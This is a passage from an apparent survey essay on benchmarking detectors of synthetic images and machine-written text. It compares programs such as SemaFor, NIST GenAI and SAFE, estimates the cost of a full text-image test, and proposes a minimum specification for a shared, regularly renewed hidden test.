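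NPR led by 39 points in accuracy on TextRich but only tied on TextFake. The two datasets differ in their generators and subjects, but file handling may matter as much. Zhang and colleagues re-saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors could not use the file format as a clue. Wang and colleagues did not, and they found that NPR was highly sensitive to JPEG compression.

Sharing the data is not enough to make results comparable either. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained one of the methods that Chandra and colleagues had trained on Deepfake-Eval-2024 images. Better training settings raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%, about the same as the best commercial detector's 82%, so the earlier score mostly reflected how well the method had been tuned.

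### What a complete test would cost

DARPA's Semantic Forensics program (SemaFor) aimed to detect falsified news stories and posts that combine several modalities. When it began, Turek (2019), in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, listed the "combinatorial complexity" of evaluation among the main challenges. A modest design for text-image pairs illustrates the problem:

5 image generators × 5 language models × 4 text-image relations × 2 degrees of editing = 200 conditions

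The four relations could be that the caption describes the picture correctly, gets a detail wrong, belongs to another event, or uses the picture only as an illustration. The two degrees of editing could be one altered region and a wholly generated picture. At 1,000 pairs per condition, the test would need 200,000 pairs, slightly fewer than DGM4 has. With three languages and five topics, it would need 3 million.

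Even this count leaves out pairs in which either the picture or the text is genuine. Adding genuine photos as an eleventh kind of picture and human authors as a sixth kind of writer gives 11 × 6 × 4, or 264 conditions.

Software can make the pairs with little effort, but people have to check that each caption relates to its picture as intended. At a minute per pair, checking 200,000 would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Replacing one image generator would mean remaking 40 conditions, or 40,000 pairs.

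Using fewer pairs per condition saves work but makes the scores less precise. If a detector catches 80% of the fakes, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and 8 points with 100.

A better way to reduce the number of pairs is to test only 25 of the 200 conditions, chosen so that any two settings, such as a given generator and a given relation, still occur together at least once. This takes 25,000 pairs, including 5,000 from each image generator. The test might miss a weakness that appears only when three particular settings coincide, but that seems acceptable.

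### What existing evaluations score

SemaFor came closest to a shared test of pairs. In one of Turek's examples, a news report describes a violent crowd on a rainy day, but in a recording of the event people cheer and a speaker praises the weather. Turek wanted evaluators to guard against shortcuts and planned an evaluation every eight months.

SemaFor did test captions with images. Biamby and colleagues report results on 1,368 news pairs, 256 of them falsified, and 236 Twitter pairs, 122 of them falsified. People made the fakes by hand, and the team never saw the Twitter pairs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, their detector caught 42% of the falsified news pairs and 88% of the falsified Twitter pairs. SemaFor's first-phase goal was 80% at that false-alarm rate, so the detector met the goal on the Twitter pairs but fell far short on the news pairs.

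SemaFor ended in September 2024, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, agreed to take over the AI FORCE competition. According to DARPA's *Challenge 3* page, that competition covers images, audio and video, but not text. The institute has also helped run a series of challenges called SAFE. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes one on synthetic video. Another, held in early 2026, was about finding edits in images, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026).

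NIST is an obvious candidate to run a shared test. It started its GenAI program with text and planned to add multimodal tasks later, but in autumn 2026 it listed no challenge on text-image pairs. It listed challenges on text and on image watermarks as ongoing, and challenges on images and audio as upcoming. The text challenge is behind schedule. In February, NIST (2026) planned to run its two scored phases between July and October, but the later schedule on NIST's *GenAI* page has a trial run in September and October and no date for either scored phase.

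NIST's 2025 image test cannot measure how well a detector compares a picture with a text. Teams generated the pictures from written scenarios, but NIST (2025) barred detectors from using the scenario files and required them to process each image independently. The ban makes sense in a test of image forensics, because a scenario could reveal which pictures were generated.

*Beyond Surface Artifacts* (Dou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepModal-Bench to test whether a detector trained on some modalities works on one absent from its training data. Its four source datasets contain video, audio and images but no text. DetectZoo, the toolkit from Ebrahimi and colleagues, includes text among its 22 datasets and 61 detectors, but each detector receives a text, an image or a recording alone. A user could run it on a post's text and image separately and combine the scores, but this is late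 fusion, which cannot detect an out-of-context pair.

| | What a detector receives | Text-image pairs? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaFor | News stories and posts | Yes | Ended in 2024 |
| AI FORCE and SAFE | Images, audio or video | No | SAFE image challenge held in early 2026 |
| NIST GenAI | Texts or images | No | Text challenge in its trial phase; image challenge upcoming |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Images, audio or video | No | Fixed collection from 2024 |
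| DetectZoo | Texts, images or audio | No | Toolkit released in 2026 |
| DeepModal-Bench | Video, audio or images | No | Published in 2026 |

New competitions continue to divide the subject in other ways. For instance, ACM Multimedia's *GenText-Forensics* challenge (2026) was about forged text inside images, such as altered documents.

### Is a single standard a good idea?

Flaws in a popular benchmark can affect every detector tuned on it. GenImage gave image detectors a common test, but a later analysis found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted the results. Any detector tuned on GenImage could have learned those differences. Developers can also overfit to a test set once they have access to it. Guo and Zubiaga, for example, trained partly on test pairs that their own model had labeled. Finally, any fixed collection will soon lack examples from the latest generators.

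Hidden test sets prevent much of the overfitting. In NIST's text challenge, NIST runs teams' software on its own servers, and the test data may never become public. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a competition in which teams received unlabeled test images and had 24 hours to return their answers. It still attracted 337 participants, so secrecy does not seem to deter people from entering.

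Keeping test data secret, however, prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Researchers found many of the flaws in older datasets because anyone could inspect the data. Organizers could release each test set when they replace it. NIST disconnects most submitted software from the internet, which would rule out detectors that search the web for a photo's original caption. To include these detectors, organizers would have to supply a fixed collection of web pages for them to search.

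Renewing a benchmark regularly keeps it current as generators age, and SemaFor's eight-month cycle and AI FORCE's four-week tasks are precedents. But scores from different years are not comparable. If organizers keep the submitted software, as NIST's method allows, they can run old detectors on the new test to see whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse detector.

Another objection is that users need different information. A platform that labels AI-generated posts needs to know where the picture came from, while a fact-checker needs to know whether the claim is true. Giving every pair several labels lets both use the same data. NIST's text challenge already works somewhat like this, since a detector has to estimate both whether a machine wrote a text and what share of the public would believe it.

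A pair with more labels is more likely to have a wrong one. If each of four labels had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 19% of pairs would have at least one error. When Chandra and colleagues checked a sample of their images a second time, the labelers disagreed on 9%. Every disagreement involved the label "unknown", so none was between "real" and "fake". The researchers then excluded the unknown items, which probably made the test easier than real moderation.

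The objections are convincing against a fixed public dataset with one "fake" label. They are much weaker against a hidden test that changes regularly and has several labels, although someone would have to fund it every year.

### A minimum specification

A shared test that meets these objections would need at least the following:

1. The detector receives the image and the text together. It returns separate scores for whether the image is synthetic or edited, whether a machine wrote the text, whether the two belong together, and whether the claim is false.
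2. Every pair has a label for each of these questions, and "unknown" is an allowed answer.
3. Genuine and synthetic halves occur in every combination. Each photo and caption appears in both matching and mismatched pairs, and some of the forgeries have captions written to fit them.
4. The organizers know who or what wrote each text because they commissioned or generated it. A smaller set of real posts, without labels for the origin of the text, shows whether the results hold outside the laboratory.
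5. The organizers have permission to share the photos, and they distribute the files themselves instead of links or post IDs. They save genuine and forged images in the same format.
6. Developers get a public training set and a public validation set. The test set stays hidden until its replacement is ready, and no news event appears in more than one set.
7. New generators and new kinds of forgery enter at least once a year, and the organizers rerun earlier detectors on each new test.
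8. Results include AUROC and the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. NIST's image test used 10%, but if 1% of posts were fake, even a detector that caught them all would then be right in only 9% of its flags. At 1%, about half would be right.
9. Every result appears beside the scores of a text-only detector, an image-only detector and a program that calls everything fake.
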